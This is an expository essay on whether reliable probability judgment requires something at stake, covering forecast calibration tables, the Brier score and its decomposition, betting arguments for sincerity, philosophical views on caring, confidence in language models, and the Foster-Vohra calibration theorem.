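# Does Calibration Require Stakes? How Feedback, Incentives and Selection Shape Reliable Judgment

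## What calibration is, and what could count as a stake

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a judge gives to events and how often those events occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The judge can also be a committee, a betting market or a computer program. Meteorologists came to the idea early. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, an Australian government astronomer, was urging forecasters to include a number with every weather prediction to show how sure they were. Psychologists began studying calibration in laboratory experiments some decades later, and computer scientists now measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

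One view is that a judge must have something to lose to become calibrated. Another is that learning the outcomes and being scored fairly is enough. The dispute is hard to pin down, partly because "something to lose" covers several different arrangements, and partly because people confuse knowing how uncertain things are with saying so.

A judge's *credence* is the probability she privately assigns to a claim, which may differ from the one she reports. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review written for the US Defense Department, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips point out that a credence is an internal state, and that there is no "right" probability in the world to check it against. If a judge gives one claim 70% and it proves false, that doesn't show she is poorly calibrated, but it does if she gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true. Calibration is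 therefore a property of a long record, not of a single forecast.

### Building a calibration table

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to measure calibration. A researcher collects many probability judgments whose outcomes are known and groups them by stated probability (everything from 60% to 69% together, for example). The researcher then calculates the share of each group that came true and compares it with the group's average stated probability. On a graph of share against stated probability, perfect calibration is the diagonal line.

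In an invented example, it rains on 30 of 100 days. Ada forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. Ben says 90% on 20 of the days and 15% on the other 80. Cleo sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she says 100% when he says 90%, and 5% when he says 15%.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Share rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Ben | 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
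| Ben | 15% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Cleo | 100% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Cleo | 5% | 80 | 12 | 15% |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Cleo is *overconfident*: her probabilities are more extreme than her record supports. (When a judge gives ranges instead of probabilities, overconfidence means ranges that are too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when people name a range that should hold the true value 98% of the time, the truth falls outside it in 20 to 50% of cases.)

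The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is a common way to summarize such a table in one number. It averages the gap between the stated and actual figures, weighting each group by its size. Cleo is ten points off in both groups, so her ECE is 0.10. Ada and Ben each have an ECE of zero.

A real record is never this clean, because the shares vary by chance. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, allow for this with a band around each stated probability $f$, of half-width $2.576\sqrt{f(1-f)/N}$ for a group of $N$ forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's results should fall inside the band 99% of the time. For Ben's 80 days at 15%, the band runs from about 5% to 25%, so a fairly bad forecaster's results could fall inside it too. That makes a hundred days of forecasts weak evidence that someone is calibrated, though enough to illustrate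 the idea.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Ben's forecasts are more useful than Ada's, but the table's last column doesn't reflect that. His forecasts have *resolution*, meaning that they separate days with different chances of rain. Ada's have no resolution, but a judge can be calibrated without it.

A *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score, can register both qualities at once. The best known comes from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, take the stated probability $p$, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

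$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Lower is better. Ada loses $0.7^2 = 0.49$ on each of the 30 rainy days and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on each of the 70 dry ones, for an average of 0.21. Ben's losses are tiny on the 18 days when he said 90% and rain came (0.01 each) and large on the two when it didn't (0.81 each). At 15%, he loses 0.7225 on each of 12 wet days and 0.0225 on each of 68 dry ones. Altogether that comes to 12 points over 100 days, or 0.12. (Anyone who looks up the original paper will find a forecaster like Ada scoring 0.42. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles everything.)

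Where does the difference between 0.21 and 0.12 come from? The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the Brier score into three terms:

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Here $P_k$ is one of the probabilities the forecaster uses, $n_k$ is the number of days on which she uses it, $f_k$ is the share of those days that were rainy, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all days that were rainy. The first term is calibration error. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. The middle term is resolution, which is subtracted because it improves the score. The last term is base uncertainty, which depends only on the weather.

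| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to see the same arithmetic. Each of a forecaster's groups is relabeled with the share that came true. Cleo's "100%" becomes 90% and her "5%" becomes 15%, which makes her forecasts the same as Ben's. Her calibration error is the amount by which relabeling lowers her Brier score, 0.13 minus 0.12. Her resolution is the difference between the score she would get by always stating the average and her relabeled score, 0.21 minus 0.12.

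Cleo is miscalibrated but scores far better than Ada, who is perfectly calibrated. Cleo's fault is also easier to repair. The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert say in their teaching material that statistical correction can, in principle, always enforce calibration but can't create resolution. Anyone with Cleo's record could convert her forecasts into Ben's, but nobody could do the same with Ada's, because they contain no information about which days are different. So if stakes improved only calibration, they would provide a benefit that statistical correction can sometimes provide too.

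The other relevant scoring rule, the *log score*, is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Cleo said "100%" on two days that stayed dry, so she had given zero probability to what happened, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Those two days make her total score minus infinity, whatever she forecast on the other 98. Both the Brier score and the log score are *proper*, which means that a judge gets her best expected score by reporting her true credence.

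### Calibrated is not the same as honest

Ada's forecasts could be perfectly calibrated even if every one were insincere. If she knew everything Ben knows each morning, she might privately think rain was 90% likely on some days and 15% likely on others, but always say "30%" to avoid looking foolish. Her calibration table would be the same as if she believed her forecasts.

The opposite combination, being honest but miscalibrated, is more familiar. Cleo is an example if she is really certain of rain on those 20 days.

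Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, gave these virtues separate names. *Consistency* is the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast, and *quality* is the match between her forecast and the weather. He added a third, *value*, which is the benefit to whoever uses the forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Outsiders can check quality with a rain gauge, but consistency is much harder to check because it requires access to the forecaster's judgment.

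The Weather Channel, a US commercial broadcaster, shows how much trouble this causes. Bickel and Kim collected its online forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. It gave a same-day rain chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and rain followed 5.5% of the time. With that many forecasts the 99% band runs only from about 18.5% to 21.5%, so bad luck is not a serious explanation. (Nor is this overconfidence, by the way. "20%" is *less* extreme than the record would have supported. The forecasts leaned toward rain.)

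One explanation is that the forecasters deliberately reported numbers that differed from their real estimates. Nate Silver, a statistician who writes about prediction, argues in *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) that viewers forgive a forecast of rain that ends in sunshine, but curse the forecaster when unannounced rain ruins their picnic. In a passage from his book that Econlib reproduces, Silver contrasts this with the National Weather Service, a government agency. When it forecasts a 20% chance of rain, it rains 20% of the time. On this account, the commercial forecasters' reports were worse because they had more at stake in the audience's reaction.

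But Bickel and Kim, after corresponding with a Weather Channel meteorologist, suggest that the forecasters didn't edit the rain probability directly. They changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the probabilities to fit. The software seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as more or less the same, meaning "dry". If so, the 20% figure may have been nobody's credence, rather than a credence that someone had shaded. The forecasts for seven to nine days ahead also suggest that pleasing the audience doesn't explain all of the miscalibration. Human forecasters rarely changed those, and they were still poor. The machine, which had no incentive to please viewers, gave a 60% chance of rain in 2,306 of its 15,742 nine-day forecasts, although it rained no more than 32% of the time after any forecast value at that range.

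The calibration table doesn't show whether the overstated rain forecasts came from shading or bad software, or whether they were bad for the viewers. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research allows that deliberate overforecasting may be justified where a miss would do serious harm, as with fog at an airport. The case does show that a consequence can act separately on the credence and on the report. It can change the credence by making a judge look harder, practice more or drop a flattering belief, and it can make the report more or less candid. Evidence that stakes improve one of these isn't evidence that they improve the other.

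### Five things "consequences" can mean

*Feedback* is learning how the judged matter turned out, whether or not anything is gained or lost. Ben gets feedback when he walks outside and looks at the rain gauge. Theory suggests that feedback alone matters a great deal. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that an assessor who knows all the earlier outcomes when she makes each new judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, she can expect it only if she regards the events as independent of one another, which is a strong condition. This result concerns what a consistent reasoner should expect of herself, and real people may fall short of it.

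A *score* is the number that a scoring rule produces. Someone could keep Ben's Brier score for years without showing it to him. He would then have a score and feedback from the gauge, but the score would not affect what he does.

An *incentive* is a reward or penalty attached to the judgment, which the judge acts to gain or avoid. Ben has an incentive if his employer pays a bonus for a low Brier score and he forecasts with the bonus in mind. An incentive doesn't have to reward accuracy. Brier devised his score because earlier verification systems had led forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected.

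A *stake* is a gain or loss to the judge itself, in something it needs or wants. Most incentives people face are also stakes, though often small ones. But a person can have one without much of the other. Someone who competes hard for points in an online forecasting game and forgets them a week later has an incentive but very little at stake. A farmer whose harvest depends on the weather has a great deal at stake, even if nobody ever asks him for a probability.

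*Selection* removes poor judges or reduces their influence while better ones persist. It can work even if the judges neither learn nor want anything. If a television station replaces its worst forecaster every year, the calibration of its staff may improve even though no individual forecaster changes how they forecast.

Feedback, incentives, stakes and selection usually occur together in ordinary life, so famous examples of good calibration are weaker evidence about its causes than they seem. *How generalizable is good judgment?*, a study of forecasters across several kinds of task, lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own domains, and connects this to regular, clear feedback. That may well be right, but a bookmaker who misprices horses also loses money, and eventually his business. He is subject to all four factors at once,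 so we can't tell from his record which of them made him well calibrated. The meteorologists are more informative, since a public forecaster's pay doesn't usually depend on the accuracy of each day's forecast.

### How a language model is made, and where its confidence shows

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which improves the log score, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers now get a growing share of their improvements from the next stage, post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international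 scientific assessment. An important part of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces whole answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, the grader is an automatic check against a known solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or "I don't know" from a wrong answer. It also ignores any confidence the model states with its answer, and so "leaves the confidence unsupervised", as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts it.

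One of the two usual measures of such a model's confidence is the *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. It is always available, but it measures confidence in a string of words, which isn't quite the same as confidence in a claim. It can also be inflated in models that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens look nearly certain even when the steps before them were shaky. Damani and colleagues found this inflation when they averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens.

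The other place is a *stated number*, such as the "85%" a model writes when asked for a percentage. This is the figure an ordinary user sees. It is generated text, and it isn't guaranteed to track whatever the model's internal workings carry about the answer being right. In small models, the stated number can be close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that these models give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

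Researchers can also look for a signal in the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports well-calibrated information about accuracy there, along a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs the model's stated confidence. Treating the internal signal as the model's credence and the stated confidence as its report would make the mismatch a failure of honesty rather than of knowledge. This analogy is useful, but it assumes that the signal plays the role in a model that belief plays in a person, which extracting the signal doesn't establish.

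### Four judges compared

Here is how a salaried weather forecaster, a gambler, a wild animal and a language model in training fare on the list.

| | Feedback | Score | Incentive | Stake | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Daily | Yes, where the service verifies forecasts | Depends on employer and audience | Modest: reputation, perhaps a job | Weak |
| Gambler | After every bet | Winnings, a rough substitute | Money | Yes, if the money matters to the gambler | Those who go broke stop playing |
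| Wild animal | Patchy | None | Food, pain, safety | Its life | Strong, over generations |
| Language model in training | The next token, or a grade | The log score, then the reward | Disputed | None obvious | Arguably |

Winnings measure a gambler's judgment only against the odds on offer, so a badly calibrated gambler can get rich if the bookmaker is worse. An animal's feedback is patchy because it often can't learn whether it was right. A deer that flees from a rustle, for example, never finds out what made the noise. The deer also doesn't state probabilities, so an observer has to infer its credences from its behavior, and honest reporting isn't an issue.

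The language model is the hardest row to classify. In reinforcement learning, its reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters, not a wage that the model collects and spends. The reward counts as an incentive if the model *acts to gain it*. If the model is simply what the algorithm leaves behind, training looks more like selection, applied to behaviors instead of judges, in which behaviors that score well persist and the rest fade. Neither reading obviously gives the model something it needs or wants. The score also stops when training ends. A model that answers the public with fixed parameters typically gets no information about how its answer turned out unless the user supplies it.

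## The case that reliable judgment needs something to lose

People give at least four different reasons for thinking that a reliable judge must have something to lose. Some say that losses get rid of bad judges. Some say that the risk of a loss makes people admit what they really believe. Others hold that a degree of belief is simply a readiness to risk something. Still others hold that nobody can understand a claim without caring whether it is true. Evidence for one of these reasons can be irrelevant to the others.

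### Losses remove bad judges

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, popularized the phrase "skin in the game" for sharing in the harm that one's own decisions may cause. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, turn it into a rule: anyone whose actions might hurt others should risk some of the damage. Economists usually treat penalties as a way to change behavior, but Taleb and Sandis emphasize that penalties also remove people who make bad decisions. Bad drivers are exposed to the accidents they cause, so they eventually stop driving. Similarly, unskilled forecasters who bear the losses from their mistakes "would eventually go bankrupt or out of business", though they could keep making mistakes for a whole career if they didn't bear those losses.

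The argument covers two kinds of bad judge, crooks and fools. A crook knows about a risk and hides it, like a builder who skimps on the foundation because no inspector will look there. Exposure to the damage deters crooks fairly quickly. Fools don't know they are wrong, so the threat of a loss doesn't change their minds, and only actual losses remove them.

Their mathematics is about the crook. Take a fund manager who collects a share $\gamma$ of each year's profit, pays nothing back after a loss, and is out of a job after the first losing year. If a year is profitable with probability $F$, and the average profit in such a year is $G$, then over a long career the manager can expect to earn about

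$$\gamma\, G\,\frac{F}{1-F}$$

The size of the eventual loss doesn't appear in this formula. As a hypothetical example, suppose the manager's share is 20%. A strategy that makes \$2 million in 60% of years and loses \$1 million in the others gains the clients an average of \$0.8 million a year and earns the manager \$0.6 million in total. A strategy that makes \$1 million in 90% of years and loses \$15 million in the others costs the clients an average of \$0.6 million a year but earns the manager \$1.8 million in total.

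A forecaster who says "no crash this year" every year will usually be right, and Taleb and Sandis think that forecasters with nothing at risk will drift toward predictions like that. They advise ignoring what forecasters say and looking at what they have in their portfolios.

A forecaster who gives a crash a 3% chance every year may be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone how bad the crash would be. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, makes this point about wars and pandemics, where the error in the probability can be small while the error in the size of the harm is unlimited. So a good Brier score on yes-or-no questions wouldn't satisfy this camp, whose complaint isn't quite about calibration.

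The filtering argument predicts that people who have lasted in a trade that punishes error will be better judges than newcomers, and better than veterans of a trade that doesn't. Paying volunteers for accuracy in an hour-long experiment doesn't test this, because nobody goes bankrupt. Commodity markets are a better place to look. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they work as a filter. According to his *Could gambling save science* (1995), most people who try them "lose their stake and quit within a year", and the minority who haven't gone broke dominate the market.

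But a market filters for money, and that can be a poor guide to calibration. Imagine the three rain forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, trading tickets that pay \$1 if it rains. Ada always says 30%, so she will buy or sell at 30 cents. On the 20 days when Ben says 90%, he buys a ticket from her, for \$6 in all, and collects \$18. On the other 80 days he sells her one, for \$24 in all, and pays out \$12. Ada is perfectly calibrated and has lost \$24. Cleo, who is overconfident, would make the same trades as Ben and win exactly as much, so this market would drive out the calibrated forecaster and keep the overconfident one. (It would go differently if Cleo bet everything she owned whenever she felt certain. The first dry day would ruin her.)

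The filter may also be very slow. Taleb and Sandis stress that even a long record reveals little about the risk when rare disasters cause most of the damage. I think this is right, but it also counts against their remedy, because a trader who ignores a once-in-fifty-years crash has a good chance of retiring rich before it comes.

Taleb and Sandis call skin in the game necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They mention chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies out of overconfidence and take more risk as a result. The claim that it is necessary is also weaker than it sounds, because they count damage to a reputation as skin in the game, so a weather forecaster with a public record already has some. The filtering argument doesn't show that a judge has to mind losing, since selection can work on judges that want nothing.

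### A wager as a test of sincerity

Before the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver, whose model had Barack Obama well ahead, publicly offered to bet a television host on the result. Some people thought this was undignified. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended the offer in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), and the title became the sincerity argument's slogan.

A bet taxes people who don't believe what they are saying. Suppose a pundit says a candidate is 90% likely to win but thinks the race is a toss-up. If she has to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if the candidate wins, she expects to lose 40 cents. A pundit who believes the 90% expects to break even. In a later post, *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok adds that a tax reduces the supply of whatever it falls on, and that this one "causes people to think more carefully". Thinking more carefully might improve the credence itself,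 but the other effects are on what people say, so this is mainly an argument about honesty.

Tabarrok also wanted Silver's newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model gave, choosing the side at random and revealing it only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to favor either candidate, but would supposedly care a lot about accuracy. Whether he would depends on his attitude to risk. Suppose he privately gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning but publishes 60%. If the newspaper buys him a ticket at 60 cents that pays \$1 if the candidate wins, he gains 30 cents on average, and if it sells one on his behalf, he loses 30 cents on average. The random choice of side makes his average gain zero whatever number he publishes. Honesty only reduces how much his payoff varies. His average squared gain or loss, which equals his expected Brier score, is 0.09 if he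 publishes 90% and 0.18 if he publishes 60%. A forecaster who dislikes risk would therefore want to be honest, but one who is indifferent to risk would have no financial reason to prefer any number.

In an early version of *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complains that academic institutions reward scientists for being popular instead of right. He proposes a market in which scientists formally "stake their reputation" on disputed questions. The price of a ticket that pays off if a claim proves true would show the current consensus, and anyone who thought the consensus foolish could profit by betting against it. *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, declares the idea vindicated because a betting market predicted very well which of 21 social-science studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't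 show how well the same people would have predicted the results if simply asked.

The best-known objection is that people bet for reasons other than expecting to win. A farmer might insure against a ruinous drought by betting on one at terrible odds, even while thinking it unlikely. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, makes the general point that what matters is how a bet fits with everything else the person owns. Tabarrok replies that many bets, such as one he made about how an expert would answer a particular question, are too peculiar to serve as insurance.

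The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would tax ideas. Bryan Caplan, a keen bettor, answers in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax* that it taxes thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners offer good criticism. In his "Bettor's Oath", part of a 2013 post on Econlib, Caplan says that the loser of a bet has more honor than people "who live by loose and idle talk".

If the sincerity argument is right, a demand to bet should make people withdraw their claims or tone them down, especially where they gain by exaggerating. It should have much less effect on someone who is sincerely wrong. Cleo is certain of rain on her 20 days, so she would happily pay 99 cents for a ticket. Losing the money might teach her something, but she might also learn by checking her record.

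### Belief as a readiness to bet

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, went further in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He held that to believe something to a certain degree is to be disposed to act in a certain way, so a bet does more than reveal a belief that already existed. Betting is the clearest example, but someone who walks to the station is also in effect betting that the train will run. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently and published a full account of it in 1937.

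In de Finetti's version, a person names a fair price for a ticket, and an opponent then decides whether the person buys or sells at that price. Tabarrok's scheme had no such opponent. An opponent who knows better will pick the side on which a dishonest price loses money. Suppose Dan thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays \$1 if it doesn't, so the opponent sells him both.

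| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for 60¢ | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Dry ticket, bought for 60¢ | −60¢ | +40¢ |
| Dan's total | −20¢ | −20¢ |

Dan loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If Dan had said 40% for each, the opponent would have bought both tickets from him for 80 cents and collected a dollar. Dan can avoid a guaranteed loss only if his two prices add up to \$1. Similar examples yield the other basic rules of probability. Ramsey thought the main problem was that somebody in Dan's position values the same thing differently depending on how it is offered, which is inconsistent even if no bookmaker ever exploits it.

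A forecaster can be consistent without being calibrated. When Cleo says 5% for rain, she says 95% for dry, and these add up to 100%, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. She is still likely to lose money to an opponent who has studied her record. If her next hundred days are like the last, the opponent buys 80 rain tickets from her at 5 cents, for \$4, and collects \$12. On the days when she is certain of rain, the opponent sells her 20 tickets for \$20 and pays out \$18. Cleo loses \$10 over 100 tickets, or 10 cents per ticket, which equals her expected calibration error of 0.10. An opponent can exploit her miscalibration this precisely only if somebody has already kept track of the outcomes.

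The theory requires a judge who prefers some outcomes to others, since otherwise nothing would count as losing, but the judge need not bet real money. People have credences about many things they will never bet on, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Ramsey thought money was a poor measure of belief anyway, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person and because some people enjoy gambling or hate it. He measured belief through preferences in general.

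For a language model, this means that a stated "85%" expresses a credence only if it fits with what the model does. For example, if wrong answers are penalized more heavily, the model should answer "I don't know" more often, starting with the questions where its stated confidence is low. An experimenter can check this, but the result would bear on whether the model has credences, which could be real and still badly calibrated.

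### Caring whether one is right

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". One of his examples, retold in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, is about a woman whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" lowered her jeans in public to free it. Someone translating this into German must choose among several equivalents of "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and some closer to "bashful". Haugeland thought that choosing correctly requires seeing that the scene was embarrassing, which in turn requires a sense of self that events can injure.

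This claim has held up poorly as a prediction about what machines would be unable to do. In *Haugeland’s understanding*, a sympathetic reading, Lemelin (2025) concedes that language models now handle ambiguity, context and common sense, often as well as people seem to. Lemelin still argues that a system that doesn't care isn't really reading, however good its output. This may be true, but it limits the claim to understanding, and a system could lack understanding in this sense and still be well calibrated.

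Haugeland comes closer to the subject of calibration in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis. He says science is credible because it "sticks its neck out". Its theories rule out some experimental results, and those results sometimes turn up anyway. A person who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because she would have no reason to resolve them. This kind of caring is different from fear of a penalty, since a scientist with a secure job and no rivals can have it. She has a stake in the broad sense, because every error would deprive her of something she wants, but that stake doesn't have to come from a bookmaker or employer.

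The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction in the 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith's *Reckoning and Judgment* summarizes *reckoning* as the calculation at which computers excel and *judgment* as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Keer's 2022 review, *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes the book's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong one. The computer can't register the mistake because it can't tell a particular stick from "whatever is in the slot". A system with judgment would know that its picture of the world can be wrong, and would defer to the world when the two disagree.

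Smith's argument suggests a prediction about calibration, though Smith isn't writing about that subject. A reckoning system might be well calibrated while the world resembles its training data, then stay just as confident after the world has changed. People with every kind of commitment make this mistake too, so a fair test would have to compare them with reckoning systems.

Some researchers want to build machines that care. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, blood sugar and so on within the limits of survival. They propose robots with soft bodies that the robots must maintain in a similar way. The design begins, in a phrase that *Mind the matter* quotes, by "introducing vulnerability". (Whether it would be wise to build machines with needs is a separate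 matter.)

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a simple version in software. They don't think filtering is enough, because when a designer culls a population of simulated agents, the agents are unaware of it. Their own network classified images of handwritten digits. Low digits could slow its learning, and high digits could speed it up. At regular intervals, the network tested on recent examples whether the change in speed would make it more accurate, then "ingested" the digit or rejected it. Meanwhile, the experimenters kept swapping the labels, so that zeros became "nines", for instance.

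With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving. Man and colleagues present this as a benefit of having skin in the game.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of vulnerability. The winning network could adjust its learning rate sensibly, whereas one competitor had a fixed rate and another, whose rate changed at random, performed erratically. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the rate. In their published pseudocode, ingesting a digit changes the rate in the direction the network *predicted*, whatever the digit really was, so a misread digit does no direct harm. The benefit could come entirely from trying out two learning rates on recent labeled examples, which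 is a use of feedback. They also measured accuracy, not calibration.

### Borrowed stakes

Anyone who thinks that calibration requires stakes has to explain how a machine with nothing obvious to lose could be calibrated. The usual explanation is that the machine learns from people who did have something to lose. Engineers' tables of safe loads are reliable partly because bridges fell down and engineers suffered the consequences, and bookmakers' odds are reliable partly because careless bookmakers went out of business. A language model trained on the tables and the odds can give sensible probabilities without risking anything, but on this view it couldn't if nobody had ever risked anything.

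Haugeland distinguishes original meaning from derivative meaning, which a thing has only because something else conferred it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) argues similarly about consciousness that when a model writes about its feelings, the words come from people who had feelings. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts human judgments, where errors can damage livelihoods and relationships, with a model's, which depend on statistical patterns in text. But people with livelihoods and relationships wrote that text. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) holds that in current systems the stakes "sit entirely outside the architecture", and proposes tying the machine's calculations to stakes that humans bear.

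The simplest case is a program that looks up the betting odds on an election and repeats them, which will be about as well calibrated as the bettors. Researchers can measure how much AI forecasters rely on such market prices. If the argument is right, the forecasters should get worse when they can't see the prices. A language model should also be better calibrated on subjects where writers suffered for their mistakes than on subjects where mistakes had little consequence for them, and it should be worst calibrated on questions that nobody ever had a reason to get right.

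A model might instead do well on the first kind of subject because the text contains outcomes. From a century of rainfall records, it could learn to estimate a 30% chance of rain accurately, even though the clerk who recorded the figures lost nothing when it rained. So the model may have learned from people's feedback without relying on their stakes. Programs that learn without human examples are even harder to explain if reliable judgment needs stakes. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned to estimate its chances of winning by playing against itself, with no human games or market to copy.

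A defender could answer that machines borrow their stakes from people, who wrote the rules of chess and cared enough about rain to measure it. But by that standard, a child who learns from her parents that the stove is hot has borrowed her stakes too, so the argument no longer separates machines from people.

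## The case that feedback and fair scoring are enough

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a short computer program can become calibrated about any sequence of events, given only a record of its forecasts and what happened. The program has nothing at stake, and because it uses no other information about the events, its calibration can't come from people who had something at stake. Their theorem is the most direct evidence against the claim that calibration requires stakes.

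### A forecaster who expects to be calibrated

The theorem answers a puzzle that the British statistician Philip Dawid had raised. Kadane and Lichtenstein describe a result in which a forecaster who learns every outcome expects to be calibrated, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved a strong form of it. If the forecaster's credences are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, she must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This also applies to subsets of days picked by a critic, such as Mondays or days after a storm. As long as the critic chooses each day using information available the evening before, the forecaster must expect her average forecast for the chosen days to match the share of them that are rainy.

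Dawid found this more disturbing than reassuring. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and for years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. The common-sense response is to name higher temperatures. But if she is coherent, every forecast already takes the earlier days into account, so she has to regard the whole run as an astonishing coincidence. Dawid concluded that she should treat her own credences like software and replace them when they perform badly, even though doing so is strictly incoherent.

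So a forecaster who expects to be calibrated may not be. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Her beliefs are coherent, but her forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong.

Oakes (1985) showed that any fixed rule for turning the past record into one definite forecast can fail. An adversary who knew the rule and controlled the weather could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. The forecasts would then be miscalibrated, because it would rain on every day given a low chance of rain and on no others.

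### Why it helps to toss a coin

Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomize. The adversary still knows the forecasting rule and the whole history, but must choose the weather before the forecast is randomly drawn.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain the proof as a game. Suppose the adversary had to announce a plan in advance, including any randomizing. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10% or so, and be close to calibrated. In this game, one side's loss is the other's gain and both can randomize. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, therefore implies that the forecaster has a randomizing strategy that does just as well without hearing the plan.

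This shows that a strategy exists, but not what it is. Foster's (1999) *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method simple enough to follow by hand. The forecaster divides the probability scale into, say, ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and always forecasts the middle of a band. Before each forecast, the forecaster looks up how often it has rained on the days when each band was used.

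1. If some band's share of rainy days lies inside the band, forecast the middle of that band. An unused band counts as fine.
2. Otherwise, find two neighboring bands where it has rained too often in the lower one and too seldom in the upper one, and choose between them at random.

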